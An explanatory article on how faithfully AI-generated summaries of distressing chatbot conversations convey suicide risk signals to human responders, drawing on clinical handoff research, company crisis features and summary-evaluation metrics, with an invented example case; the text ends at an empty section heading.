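# Fidelity of AI-generated summaries that pass distressing conversations to human responders

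## How a distressing chat reaches a human responder

A handoff is the transfer of information about a person, and of responsibility for them, from one party to another. Nurses make one at every change of shift, and helpline workers make one when they pass a caller to a colleague. Chatbot companies have begun to do something similar. Software flags a conversation in which a user may be in danger, and a human responder then takes some part in the response. The responder may be a crisis counsellor, clinician, social worker, company reviewer, or a friend or relative whom the user named in advance.

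A conversation with a chatbot can run for hours, and responders may have little time. A language model can reduce the conversation to a one-paragraph summary in seconds. A responder who reads the summary but not the source conversation knows only what the summary contains.

More than a million users a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) from data that OpenAI released in autumn 2025. Noticing distress seems easier for chatbots than directing users to help. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported research in which chatbots spotted distress well but frequently failed to refer users to resources.

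### What a responder looks for

A risk signal is anything stated or implied in the conversation that indicates how much danger the person is in. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes risk assessment as a judgment that combines many such signals.

Suicidal thoughts range from passive (a wish to be dead, with no intention of acting) to active. A person may go beyond thoughts to planning, intent and preparatory behaviour, and a responder tries to find out how far they have gone. Access to means is a separate concern because people with a means to hand are more likely to act on thoughts they already have. Crisis workers ask about these things directly. In Question, Persuade, Refer, a method that hotlines use, the helper asks whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan.

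Many people say that they have become a burden or feel cut off from everyone, but never say that they want to die. According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, those two beliefs together lead to the wish to die. A keyword search would miss most remarks of this kind.

Past behaviour is the strongest predictor. Most AI systems have no access to a user's history, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out, so a passing mention of an earlier attempt may be the only record of it that a responder gets. Protective factors also matter, such as reasons for living, people close by and treatment already under way. They can exist alongside danger, since someone with a recent loss and access to means may still have strong ties that hold them back. People also move towards crisis and back again, sometimes within one conversation, so the responder wants to know whether risk was rising or falling when the chat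 ended.

None of this amounts to a forecast of who will die by suicide. The primer quotes Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Clinicians dispute whether risk labels help at all, which is one reason for a responder to want the evidence as well as a label of "high" or "low".

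### An invented chat

In this invented example, a woman named Ruth writes to a general-purpose chatbot late on a Tuesday evening. She begins with her headaches and poor sleep, then mentions an argument at work, a recent move and several missed meals. The chatbot offers advice about sleep. Later, Ruth mentions that she has given the dog away, then adds that she has put her papers in order and that she tried to kill herself once before. The chatbot asks whether she is safe. "I'm not going to do anything, probably," she writes. She says her sister is arriving on Saturday, and the chat ends.

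Five of these facts are critical: the earlier attempt, the dog, the papers, the reply containing "probably", and the sister's arrival. The other five (sleep, the row, the move, the meals, the headaches) are background. Nobody asks Ruth about a plan or access to means, and she doesn't mention either.

| What a responder looks for | What Ruth's chat contains |
|---|---|
| Thoughts of suicide | Implied, never stated |
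| Intent | "I'm not going to do anything, probably" |
| Plan | Nobody asks |
| Access to means | Nobody asks |
| Preparatory behaviour | The dog given away, the papers put in order |
| Past attempts | One |
| Protective factors | A sister, arriving on Saturday |
| Change over time | Everyday complaints first, graver remarks later |

Some of these details fit more than one category. The move is a background fact, but it also suggests an innocent reason for the dog's departure, since the new place may not take pets. The sister is a support, but the timing of her arrival means that Ruth may be alone from Tuesday to Saturday. A good responder would ask about both, but would need to know about the dog and the day of the week to do so.

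### Three routes to a responder

One route is company review. A classifier, a small model that scans conversations for one kind of content, flags a chat. A company reviewer reads the transcript and, if the danger looks serious, the company alerts someone outside, typically a parent or a friend, who sees only the alert. Reviewers could be given a summary to save time, but a busy reviewer might then never open the transcript.

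On another route, a chatbot or an intake tool that asks the opening questions passes the person to a counsellor. Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Nicholas Jacobson and his colleagues designed, has a version of this. According to the crisis-care publication CrisisTalk, a user in a high-risk chat can keep talking to the chatbot or press a flashing button that connects them to emergency and crisis lines. Meanwhile, a member of the care team calls or texts the user to make an assessment. Each service chooses whether to give the counsellor the transcript in advance, a summary, or only an alert that the chat has turned dangerous. A counsellor with only the alert has to ask the person to start again from the beginning.

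In what clinicians call a warm handoff, one provider brings a person directly to a higher level of care. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. That research was about human providers, and Saltz and Leibowicz leave open whether a chatbot can do the same.

The last route is from one helpline worker to another. A colleague who takes over on the next shift, or calls the person back two days later, routinely relies on a note about the original call or chat. If the helpline has a summary tool, a model drafts that note from the transcript or recording. Whether the colleague can also open the full record depends on the service.

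### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one form of company review in some detail. The company began rolling out the Trusted Contact feature on 7 May 2026. An adult user names one other adult in the settings, who has a week to accept the invitation. If that person declines or doesn't answer, the user can choose someone else. Either of them can end the arrangement later.

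After that, nothing happens unless automated monitoring detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern. ChatGPT then shows the user a notice that OpenAI may inform the trusted contact. It also encourages the user to contact that person directly and offers some opening lines. According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the conversation does not go to a human reviewer, and the contact hears nothing, unless ChatGPT has first shown the user this notice.

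A small team of trained people then reviews the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If they conclude that the situation may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. The message says that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and asks the contact to check in, but it includes no chat details or transcript. In the sample message on its help page, OpenAI adds that its systems may misread conversations, that the message may not reflect how the user feels at that moment, and that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe. At launch, OpenAI described the trigger as self-harm, but the help page now refers to suicide.

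The user sees a notice, the reviewer sees the conversation, and the contact gets an alert. Neither of OpenAI's two pages mentions a summary for reviewers. The published steps also include no chance for the user to read or correct the reviewer's conclusions.

Suppose Ruth had named her sister. The sister would learn that Ruth had discussed suicide in a worrying way, but nothing about the dog or the papers. She might well ring that evening instead of waiting for Saturday. Because the alert includes so little of the conversation, it is unlikely to misreport it and it protects Ruth's privacy. But how well it works depends on the reviewer's reading of the conversation and the sister's ability to find out the rest.

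The feature also reaches only people who sign up. When NPR tried it in September 2026, a new user received no prompt to set up a contact, and the feature did not work in ChatGPT's voice mode. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no figures. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her organisation's focus groups, who had lived with suicidal thoughts, wanted an option like this that they could set up while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, was more doubtful about people who have never told anyone about such thoughts. People who seriously consider suicide tend to believe that they burden others, which makes it harder for them to nominate a contact.

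### What has changed since February 2026

In a primer for a workshop that Partnership on AI held at OpenAI's New York offices in March 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz surveyed the companies' public policies as of February. They found that some companies might pass an imminent threat to their own review teams, but they knew of none that escalated suicide or self-harm cases to the police or to direct human support, as distinct from pointing users to outside resources. OpenAI explicitly distinguished threats to others from self-harm. Under the policy in its *Helping people when they need it most*, plans to harm others went to human review, and the primer quotes the company's August 2025 statement that it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, to protect users' privacy.

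OpenAI has since added Trusted Contact for adults, building on the alerts it already offered to parents of linked teen accounts. Meta introduced its own alerts for parents in July. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), a dedicated AI system flags teenagers' chats with Meta AI, a person reviews every flagged chat, and Meta then alerts parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. Meta sends the alert even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Parents also get expert advice on how to raise the subject. Meta does not specify how much of the chat, if any, the alert repeats. The company is also building a way to contact emergency services when a user of any age appears to be at imminent risk. It already contacts them about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in the previous year.

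Google and Anthropic leave it to the user to contact a helpline. In *An update on our mental health work*, Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) announced a "one-touch" panel in Google's Gemini from which a user in crisis can chat with, call or text a hotline. They do not mention transferring the conversation. At Anthropic, a classifier scans chats with Claude for signs of suicide or self-harm and brings up a banner with helplines. The banner also offers a safety-planning tool from Koko, a nonprofit. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, neither the helplines nor Koko receives anything about the chat, so a counsellor who answers a Claude user's call knows only what the caller tells them.

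There is less evidence on Character.AI, a companion chatbot missing from the primer's company tables. A spokesperson told CrisisTalk that the company worked with Koko and with ThroughLine, which runs a directory of helplines. The reporter needed several clicks to reach those resources. Character.AI refers users to them, but there is no sign that it hands conversations to a human responder.

The February finding still holds in a narrow sense. None of the five companies is publicly known to connect a user in crisis to a professional and also send that professional an account of the conversation. OpenAI and Meta have added a human reader inside the company and an alert to someone the user knows.

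Operators of companion chatbots in California must already have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referral to a crisis line, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A 2026 bill, as the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) outlined it in May, would also require the chatbot to suspend the conversation after a second crisis expression within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the expression. How much else the moderator reads would matter a good deal, because a remark like Ruth's "probably" is mild when seen alone.

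*How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, Partnership on AI's follow-up to the workshop, lists handoffs to real-world care among the problems still open, especially when users would rather keep talking to the AI.

### How a language model writes a summary

A language model takes in the chat as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An instruction goes in with it, for instance to summarise the conversation for a crisis counsellor in a hundred words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come first in the summary, and the software picks one. The model then repeats the calculation with that token added, and so on to the end. For a summary of *n* tokens, t₁ to tₙ, the probability of the whole is a product:

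P(summary | chat) = P(t₁ | chat) × P(t₂ | chat, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | chat, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The probability of each word in the summary depends on the chat, which keeps the summary tied to what the person wrote. It also depends on any words already chosen and on patterns in the model's training text. After a summary begins "The user denies", a phrase such as "suicidal intent" becomes likely because clinical notes often continue that way. The calculation doesn't compare the finished sentence with the chat, so a developer who wants that check has to add it.

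An extractive summary, one of two kinds, copies passages word for word from the source. A program scores the passages for importance and keeps the best ones until it reaches the length limit. From Ruth's chat, it might keep the line about the dog and "I'm not going to do anything, probably". The summary can't attribute words to her that she didn't write, but it can still mislead by leaving out the papers or by including her answer without the question that prompted it.

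An abstractive summary rewrites the source in new words. A model might produce this for Ruth: "User reports work stress and poor sleep following a recent move. One previous attempt. Denies intent. Sister visiting Saturday." This summary is shorter than the extracts would be, joins facts from different parts of the chat, and looks like the notes counsellors already read. But it omits the dog and the papers, and it changes "probably" into a denial. The two kinds mix in practice, since a developer can instruct a model to paraphrase most of a chat and quote certain lines exactly.

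OpenAI has published scores for roughly this kind of AI-written note. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model specially trained to write "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can take into account in a later reply. In more than 4,000 internal evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average could reflect many small errors or a few grave ones, and OpenAI reports no score for omissions. The announcement also doesn't mention a human reader, so the scores are evidence of how well a model can write such notes, but almost no evidence of what a counsellor would do with them.

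### No direct test so far

General web and news searches found no study that tests AI summaries at the point where a chatbot passes a person in crisis to a human, though the medical and preprint databases may contain one. *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector* (Crawford, Earle and colleagues, 2026) describes a review now under way of how crisis lines use AI, which will cover part of this topic. The team had 3,380 records to screen and expects results by winter 2027. Their initial list of uses includes assessing suicide risk, identifying callers' issues, tracking what responders do and prompting them during a call.

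Their review will include studies of summary tools at helplines, if any exist. It excludes chatbots that have no tie to a crisis line, so it leaves out conversations that begin in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. For those conversations, the nearest evidence comes from decades of people handing over patients, clients and cases to one another, mostly in hospitals.

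## What handoff research asks of a summary

*Changes in Nursing Students' Clinical Handover Performance Following ISBAR‐Structured Handover Simulation Teaching* describes the core function of a handoff as making the incoming clinician's next actions more effective. After a good handoff, then, the receiver understands the case and can take the right next step. A complete and accurate note can still fall short if the reader misses the most important line or can't tell why it is there.

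What the sender says is easier to measure than what the receiver understands. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, recorded 30 doctors at a Geneva hospital as each handed over about six simulated patients. Three senior doctors agreed on a list of what each handoff needed to contain. On average, participants passed on 52% of the list, and only 37% of what they said was on it. Supervisors did no better than residents, despite having an average of 6.5 more years of experience. One of the investigators played the receiving colleague, so the results don't show what a real colleague would have understood.

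In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) tested what the receiver understands from a handoff. They interviewed paediatric interns, doctors in their first year of residency, at the University of Chicago. The outgoing intern predicted what the incoming intern would list as the important information about each patient, and why it mattered. The incoming intern then gave their own list and reasons. In 52 interviews covering 72 patients, the most important item was not conveyed 60% of the time, although the outgoing intern believed it had been. The two interns also disagreed about the reasons for 60% of the items. Both still rated the handoffs highly.

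These interns worked in good conditions. UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010) reports that they had a designated room, 10 to 15 minutes, and supervision from more experienced doctors. The gap remained even though they could look at the written handoff during the interviews. Still, this was one department in one hospital, and Chang and colleagues measured whether two doctors agreed on what mattered most. An incoming intern may have heard the crucial item and ranked it lower. The results don't include a count of harm to patients.

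To-do items reached the recipient 65% of the time and anticipatory guidance (what to do if something happens) 69%, but plain knowledge only 38%. In Ruth's case, "gave away her dog" is knowledge, "ask her tonight why she gave the dog away" is a to-do item, and "if she doesn't answer, try again before Saturday" is anticipatory guidance. A counsellor may well take in the to-do item and the guidance more readily than the knowledge. But Chang and colleagues didn't test different wordings of the same fact, so the to-do items may have reached recipients more often because they were simpler. A to-do item also contains a judgment, which in an AI summary comes from the model. A responder who reads only "ask about the dog" can't tell whether that judgment was sound, so the summary needs the fact as well as the task.

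### Why senders overrate a handoff

Chang and colleagues explain the gap with a theory from the psychology of communication, which holds that speakers overestimate how much listeners have understood because they think egocentrically. An intern who has looked after a patient all night knows what a piece of shorthand stands for and finds it hard to imagine hearing it without that knowledge, a difficulty psychologists call the curse of knowledge.

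Suppose a counsellor who has read Ruth's whole chat writes "rehomed dog after move" for a colleague. The counsellor remembers the papers and the earlier attempt, so the phrase seems alarming enough to them. The colleague, who has read nothing else, may think Ruth has a housing problem.

A language model has no sense that a handoff went well, but the imbalance is the same, because the model has the whole chat in its input and the reader has none of it. It is less clear whether its summaries suffer in the same way.

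A strong model can set its own knowledge aside when asked directly. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, Yongsatianchot (2026) gave models a psychological test in which they predict where a character will look for an object that the character didn't see being moved. Human adults' knowledge of the new location biased their answers. GPT-5 showed no such bias, though the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reasoned less well about the character's beliefs.

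A model can correctly state what someone else knows and still fail to write accordingly. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models speak as characters who could not hear or understand a nearby conversation. Across 11 open-weight models, the characters used what they could not have known at rates 67 to 72 percentage points above guessing, although most of those models could correctly state what the character had perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake, but changes to the input format raised the rate from near zero to 13 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and to 21 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between answering and writing carries over to summaries, although Zhang measured characters who reveal too much, and a bad summary explains too little.

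*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) examines a mistake closer to the interns'. Models read dialogues between two people with slightly different maps and judged whether both meant the same landmark. Given only the dialogue, the main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, recognised 68% of the cases where the two people had not reached a shared understanding. When it could also see both maps, it recognised 52%, because it tended to treat what the two could have shared as already agreed. The models were small, and not all of them showed the bias clearly.

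Another experiment concerns what is lost when knowledge is put into words. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) had language models build block structures. A single model with full information ended with 92–93% of the blocks in place. When other models had to instruct the builder, only 40–46% were in place, even though all of them could see the same plans. The single builder also had a list of legal moves at each step, which may account for part of the difference.

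VanderHoeven and colleagues also give a formula for how much of a message a listener can recover:

recoverability = |said ∩ known| / |said ∪ still to be said|

The numerator counts the speaker's statements that match what the speaker knows. The denominator counts all the speaker's statements, plus any relevant information the listener still needed. False claims, omissions and padding all lower the score. The short abstractive summary of Ruth's chat contained two of the five critical facts, left out the other three and added a false denial of intent. Excluding background facts, it scores 2/6.

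The evidence gives developers reason to test whether current models have the interns' bias when they summarise chats, but it doesn't show that they do. Developers can give a summary to someone who hasn't seen the chat and ask what that person understands and would do.

### What the receiver can't see is missing

Some handoffs fail because they omit a crucial fact. In *Communication failures in patient sign-out and suggestions for improvement* (2005), Arora, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 26 hospital interns soon after they took over the care of 82 patients from colleagues. The interns described 25 incidents that they traced to the handoff, and 21 "worst events". Most failures were omissions of information such as medications, active problems and pending tests, or faults in the process, such as having no face-to-face discussion. Nearly all of them left the receiver uncertain about a decision.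 Because the researchers asked for examples of failure, their numbers don't show how often handoffs fail.

An intern who finds an unexplained drug on a chart has a reason to ask about it, but a responder who has never heard of Ruth's papers won't know that anything is missing. An omission from a crisis summary may therefore produce false confidence.

There is less research on handoffs of psychiatric patients. Davies and Enemo-Okonkwo (2021), in *The quality of handover on an inpatient psychiatric unit*, logged 68 calls from nurses to the on-call doctor over two weeks. The nurses gave the patient's name in 49% of the calls and the ID number in 10%. An AI summary could easily do better here, since software can attach an identifier automatically.

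*Exploring the Objective Signs of Imminent Suicide Risk in Psychiatric In-patients* describes a patient whom staff moved, after a suicide attempt, from a seclusion room to the general area of a closed ward for the patient's protection. The patient later died by suicide there. Professionals who reviewed the case suggested that the new staff may have wrongly assumed that the patient's symptoms had improved and that seclusion was no longer necessary. The researchers classed this as a failure to relay the doctor's reasoning. This is a single case, and the reviewers knew the outcome when they interpreted it, but it is the same kind of failure as the interns' disagreement over reasons.

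The same researchers found that, according to the patients' records, 61.1% had neither spoken of suicidal thoughts nor shown suicidal behaviour in the 14 days before they died. So a receiver can't count on the person to repeat a warning that the handoff left out.

### Summaries written from summaries

Responders may hand off a case more than once. A colleague who calls Ruth back on Thursday may write a new note based on Tuesday's note and that call, without opening the original chat.

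Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested chains of this kind with AI agents on 56 small text games whose rules the agents had to discover. Either a single agent played eight rounds with its full history, or eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of up to 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after four rounds, and for the other two, the chain did worse than that.

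Liu then varied what the agents could read. A new agent with the complete record did as well as one that had played every round, so changing agents did not itself hurt performance. When each writer could see the full record but still had only 300 characters, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss on the games where they had lost most. A weaker model recovered 40%. Instructions to record evidence or keep a structured ledger made little difference.

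Liu also followed individual facts from note to note. In chains of notes written by one strong model, a correct fact carried over to the next note 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. If Tuesday's note on Ruth omits the dog, Thursday's probably will too. The next note repeated 60% of wrong facts and corrected 16%.

The size of the loss may be quite different at a helpline. The agents had to work out hidden rules, while callers state many facts outright, and Liu does not claim that the figures apply to real work. People may also do better than models. Liu describes an earlier experiment in which chains of human players learned a video game about as fast as individuals did. But risk, like the rules of Liu's games, may become clear only over several contacts. If Ruth mentioned the dog in one chat and the papers in the next, each might seem harmless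 on its own. A service that keeps the original conversations can avoid much of this problem by having the model write every new summary from them.

### I-PASS and SBAR

Hospitals have tried to prevent omissions with fixed headings. The most common set is SBAR, for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. I-PASS, which Amy Starmer and her team developed in 2011, adds a part about what might go wrong and a part for the receiver. Its five parts would look like this for Ruth:

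| Part of I-PASS | What it covers | Ruth's chat |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How serious and how urgent the case is | Urgent: signs of possible preparation for suicide, intent unclear |
| Patient summary | What has happened so far | Gave away the dog, put her papers in order, one past attempt. Asked if safe: "I'm not going to do anything, probably". Also headaches, poor sleep, missed meals, an argument at work, a recent move |
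| Action list | What the receiver has to do | Contact her tonight. Ask about suicidal thoughts, a plan and access to means. Ask about the dog and the papers |
| Situation awareness and contingency | What may happen, and what to do then | Her sister arrives on Saturday, so she may be alone until then. If nobody can reach her, follow the service's emergency procedure |
| Synthesis by the receiver | The receiver repeats the case back | Empty |

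Only the second row comes directly from the chat. The word "urgent", the tasks and the instructions in case of no answer are judgments, so a model that fills in every heading is assessing risk as well as summarising. The headings also change the order of the information. The doctors in Geneva, most of whom used no such tool, began 97% of their handoffs with the patient's history and left out possible complications in 54%. The abstractive summary of Ruth's chat had similar faults. It opened with stress at work and listed no tasks for the counsellor.

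The main evidence for I-PASS is a 2014 multicentre study by Starmer and colleagues. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) cites its results as 23% fewer medical errors and 30% fewer preventable adverse events. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* (Heilman, Flanigan and colleagues, 2016) gives the starting rates as 24 errors and four preventable adverse events per 100 admissions. The reductions therefore amount to five or six fewer errors and about one fewer preventable adverse event per 100 admissions.

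Starmer's team compared error rates before and after the hospitals introduced the programme. This comparison can't rule out other causes, such as new software, different staffing, or extra care from doctors who know that researchers are counting errors. It also can't separate the effect of the headings from that of the rest of the programme, which Heilman and colleagues say included two hours of teaching, an hour of simulation, an electronic tool and senior doctors who observed the handoffs. The result supports training people to hand over in this way, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that fills in the same headings for an untrained responder.

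A smaller study found a modest improvement. Smith, Buzalko and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of a Novel Handoff Communication Strategy for Patients Admitted*, added discussion and read-back to SBAR for patients moving from an emergency department to a ward. Blinded doctors scored 110 calls from before the change and 110 from after it, and the average rose from 7.6 to 8.5 out of 16. Agreement on where the patient would go next rose from 42% to 63% of calls. Doctors stated the severity of illness in only 7% of calls before and 15% after, a difference that could be due to chance. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that something other than their programme may have caused the improvement.

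Staff may stop using even a useful handoff format. Kapuria and colleagues studied an urban hospital that had tried a written I-PASS tool. Staff used it only 45% of the time and stopped when the project ended. Several found it too laborious to complete for every patient, and some suspected that night staff never read it. They recommended written handoffs only for patients who needed watching or follow-up. A model removes the labour of writing but could easily give a tired night counsellor more to read.

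### The missing last step

In the final part of I-PASS, the receiver restates the case and the sender listens for mistakes. A counsellor who had misread Ruth's summary might say, "So she's denied any intent," and someone who knew the chat would correct that at once. If software simply sends the summary, the counsellor doesn't restate it and nobody is there to catch the mistake. *Improving the Accuracy of the Gynaecology Handover Process* cites research by Behara and colleagues that describes a handover as something both parties construct together, but the receiver has no part in constructing a summary that is simply sent.

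People also often skip summarising the case back to the sender. Of the 30 doctors in Geneva, only one did this, and for just one patient. But all 30 asked questions, which the reader of a sent summary can't do either. The hospital staff Kapuria and colleagues interviewed preferred the chat function in their records system, partly because it let the receiver reply.

Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025), in *Emergence*, offer some evidence linking questions between AI agents to success on a shared task. In a simulated home, a well-informed "leader" guided a "follower" with very limited sight to an object. The leader located the object in 35% of runs, but the pair succeeded in only 17%. The follower asked an average of two questions in successful runs and one in failed runs, while the leader gave about 25 instructions in both. Easier runs may have left more room for questions, so this doesn't prove that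 asking caused the success. Another limitation is that one model played both parts.

A service could restore some of the exchange by letting the counsellor question a model that still has the chat. It could also ask the counsellor to type their understanding of the case in one line, which the model would compare with the chat. Either check could fail if the model repeats its own misreading, so the counsellor would still need access to the chat itself.

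### Warm handoffs in mental health care

In a warm handoff, the sender is present for the transfer. In primary care, according to *Examining the Utility of a Telehealth Warm Handoff in Integrated Primary Care*, the physician introduces the patient to the psychologist face to face during the same visit, so that the patient will see the psychologist as a trusted member of the team. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality says the handoff takes place in front of patients and families, who can correct what they hear. If a counsellor joined Ruth's chat and repeated that she had denied intent, Ruth could object.

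Most of the evidence concerns whether people turn up for care. *Developing an innovative pediatric integrated mental health care program* cites a systematic review that found greater engagement after warm handoffs, and a paediatric study in which attendance at first appointments rose from 51% to 78%. The paediatric result is a correlation, and families who accept an introduction may already be keener on treatment. Another study found warm handoffs less effective for adult patients whose main language was Spanish. None of these results shows that the receiver understood the case better or that fewer people came to harm.

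People who have been through bad handoffs describe problems that an introduction could prevent. In *I was worried if I don’t have a broken leg*, men who had called ambulances for mental health or substance problems recalled arriving at hospital. One, who had attempted suicide, said paramedics and hospital staff talked as if he wasn't there. His experience shows that being present is not enough if nobody speaks to the person. Another, who had suicidal thoughts, had to explain again why he had come. In *Learning from clinicians’ views of good quality practice in mental healthcare services*, a study of suicide prevention, clinicians recommended that patients meet staff from the new service before the transfer.

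A chatbot could stay in the conversation while a counsellor joins, and could show the user and the counsellor the same summary. It is less clear whether the chatbot's introduction would give the user any of the trust in the counsellor that a familiar doctor's introduction would. A counsellor must also be free when the chatbot raises the alarm, which for Ruth is late on a Tuesday evening. If nobody can join until morning, the counsellor has to start from whatever the service has kept or sent.

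## Faithfulness and completeness, and how each is measured

If the service has sent a summary, it can mislead the counsellor in two ways. It can contain claims that the chat doesn't support, or it can leave out facts that the counsellor needs. Researchers usually measure these faults separately:

faithfulness = claims in the summary that the source supports / all claims in the summary

completeness = relevant facts that the summary contains / all relevant facts in the source

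Unsupported content lowers faithfulness and omissions lower completeness, so a summary can score high on one and low on the other. If a summary of Ruth's chat said only "User has headaches", it would score 1.0 for faithfulness but 0.1 for completeness, because it includes just one of the chat's ten facts.

This kind of completeness counts all facts equally. Suppose summary A contains only Ruth's five background facts, such as the headaches and the move, and summary B contains only the five critical ones, such as the dog and the papers. Both are fully faithful and contain half of the facts, but a counsellor who read summary A would miss the critical ones and think Ruth was just having a hard month.

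An evaluator can tell A and B apart by weighting each fact for importance:

weighted completeness = total weight of the facts in the summary / total weight of all relevant facts

Each critical fact has a weight of 5 and each background fact has a weight of 1, so the total weight is 30. The table also includes scores for the short abstractive summary of Ruth's chat, which contains three background facts, two critical facts and the false denial of intent.

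| Summary | Faithfulness | Completeness | Weighted completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: background facts only | 5/5 = 1.0 | 5/10 = 0.5 | 5/30 = 0.17 |
| B: critical facts only | 5/5 = 1.0 | 5/10 = 0.5 | 25/30 = 0.83 |
| Short abstractive summary | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/10 = 0.5 | 13/30 = 0.43 |

The false denial is the most dangerous line in any of the three summaries, but it lowers the abstractive summary's faithfulness score by only a sixth. A mistake about her headaches would lower it by the same amount. An evaluator could weight unsupported claims by the harm they might do, but the usual formula doesn't.

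### Who sets the weights

The weight of 5 is arbitrary. B scores higher than A at any weight above 1, but the result of a closer comparison can depend on the weight. For example, at a weight of 5, a summary with only two critical facts scores 10/30, while a summary with one critical fact and four background facts scores 9/30. At a weight of 3, the first scores 6/20 and the second scores 7/20.

Language models agree little on which details are important unless they are given criteria. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two models grade how much it would matter if a medical note left out certain details. Their agreement was 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, agreement was 0.66, although for a different pair of models and different facts. Two clinicians who applied the same rubric to separate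 material matched the existing grades in 25 of 32 cases and were never off by more than one grade.

Another option is to learn the weights from past notes. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences of the record clinicians had carried over into their own summaries. This requires no rubric, but the model also learns the clinicians' habits. If helpline counsellors have rarely written down what callers say about their pets, a model trained on their notes will probably give a low rank to what Ruth says about her dog.

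The weights should also depend on who receives the summary. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* that some omissions arose because the same prompt was used to write summaries for emergency and primary care doctors, who need different things. A counsellor who is about to call Ruth needs to know about the earlier attempt and the papers, while Ruth's sister might most need to know that Ruth could be alone until Saturday.

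Someone has to list the relevant facts before anyone can weight them, and the list can matter more than the weights. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) scored summaries of invented patients' charts against a fixed list of key findings. The score, F1, combines completeness with the share of the summary's findings that are on the list. Ten language models scored between 0.39 and 0.55, while seven physicians, who summarised a subset of 13 patients, averaged 0.05. The physicians probably wrote much shorter summaries than the list called for, rather than missing nearly everything important. A helpline that adopts somebody else's list could likewise penalise counsellors for being brief.

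### Word overlap, embeddings and entailment

People can check a few dozen summaries by hand, but not thousands. The oldest common automatic measure, ROUGE, compares a summary with a reference summary, which is usually one that a person has written. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. In its simplest form:

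ROUGE-N = runs of N words in the reference that also appear in the summary / all runs of N words in the reference

If the reference reads "Ruth has attempted suicide before", the false sentence "Ruth has never attempted suicide before" scores 1.0 on ROUGE-1 and 0.75 on ROUGE-2, because it contains all five of the reference's words and three of its four word pairs. The true sentence "She tried to kill herself once" scores zero on both.

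BERTScore was meant to deal with paraphrase. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. For every word in the reference, the program finds the most similar word in the summary, then averages the similarities:

BERTScore recall = average, over the words in the reference, of the highest similarity to any word in the summary

BERTScore precision does the same, starting from the words in the summary. "Kill herself" now gets credit for being close in meaning to "suicide". But the sentence with "never" is likely to score well too, because it still matches the reference almost word for word.

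Both measures depend on the reference, and references are often poor. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections of doctor–patient conversations. Every note had at least one important discrepancy with its transcript, and the average was about 11 per note in one collection and seven in the other. In live use there is no reference, because nobody has written a summary yet.

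Entailment checks don't need a reference summary. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) used one on summaries of clinical trials. For each sentence of a summary, a small model estimated the probability that the trial record supports it. The faithfulness score was the share of sentences with a probability above 0.5.

A check of this kind could catch "Ruth has never attempted suicide". But it gives one verdict per sentence, so it may pass a sentence with four true claims and one false one, or a sentence that has lost a "probably". It also can't detect omissions, because it only looks at sentences that are in the summary, so Summary A would get full marks. A developer could run the check in reverse and ask whether the summary supports each sentence of the chat, but then irrelevant remarks, such as those about the weather, would count as omissions until someone had marked the facts that matter.

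### When automatic scores and physicians disagree

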